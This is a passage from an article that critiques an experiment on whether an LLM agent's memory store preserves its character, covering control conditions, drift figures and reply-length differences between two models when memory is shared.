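Tallam's alternative explanation is that almost any change to the context might move the answers this far. To test this, Tallam proposes restoring the description and clearing the memory in one condition, and replacing the memory with irrelevant text of the same length in another. Tallam acknowledges that the first condition gives the model exactly its original input, so a return to the original behavior would prove little. The irrelevant text is the more useful control because it separates the effect of the memories' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

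The rival explanation is stronger than the ratios suggest. The 50 items were the same whichever description the agent had, and the models kept nothing between calls, so once the original description was restored, each model received the same text as if nobody had ever edited it. The experiment shows that 50 unrelated items can change an agent's answers, but not that its memory preserved an earlier character. The original replies have a drift of 0 only because Tallam compared them with themselves, so the figures don't show how much two ordinary runs would differ.

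### What this suggests about replacing the model

Tallam never replaced one model with another, but the reply lengths allow a rough comparison. With the original description and no memory, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were only 9% longer than GPT-4o-mini's. With the same description and the 50 memory items, they were twice as long as GPT-4o-mini's, so sharing a memory made the two models less alike, at least in length. The two are small models from different companies, so successive versions of one model may not diverge as much.

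A new model that resembles its predecessor in a test without memory may therefore behave quite differently once it has the agent's real memories. Kang and colleagues' test of rule-following also suggests this, since giving three models the same description and memories affected only one of them.

The memory store may still carry over part of the old agent's manner. Tallam thinks the brief questions and answers encouraged brief replies, although none of them mentioned length. If so, a predecessor's terse notes could make its successor terse too. But the rest of an agent's character comes from the model's training, which no memory file contains. Memory can therefore recreate a retired model only in part, as Anthropic acknowledges.
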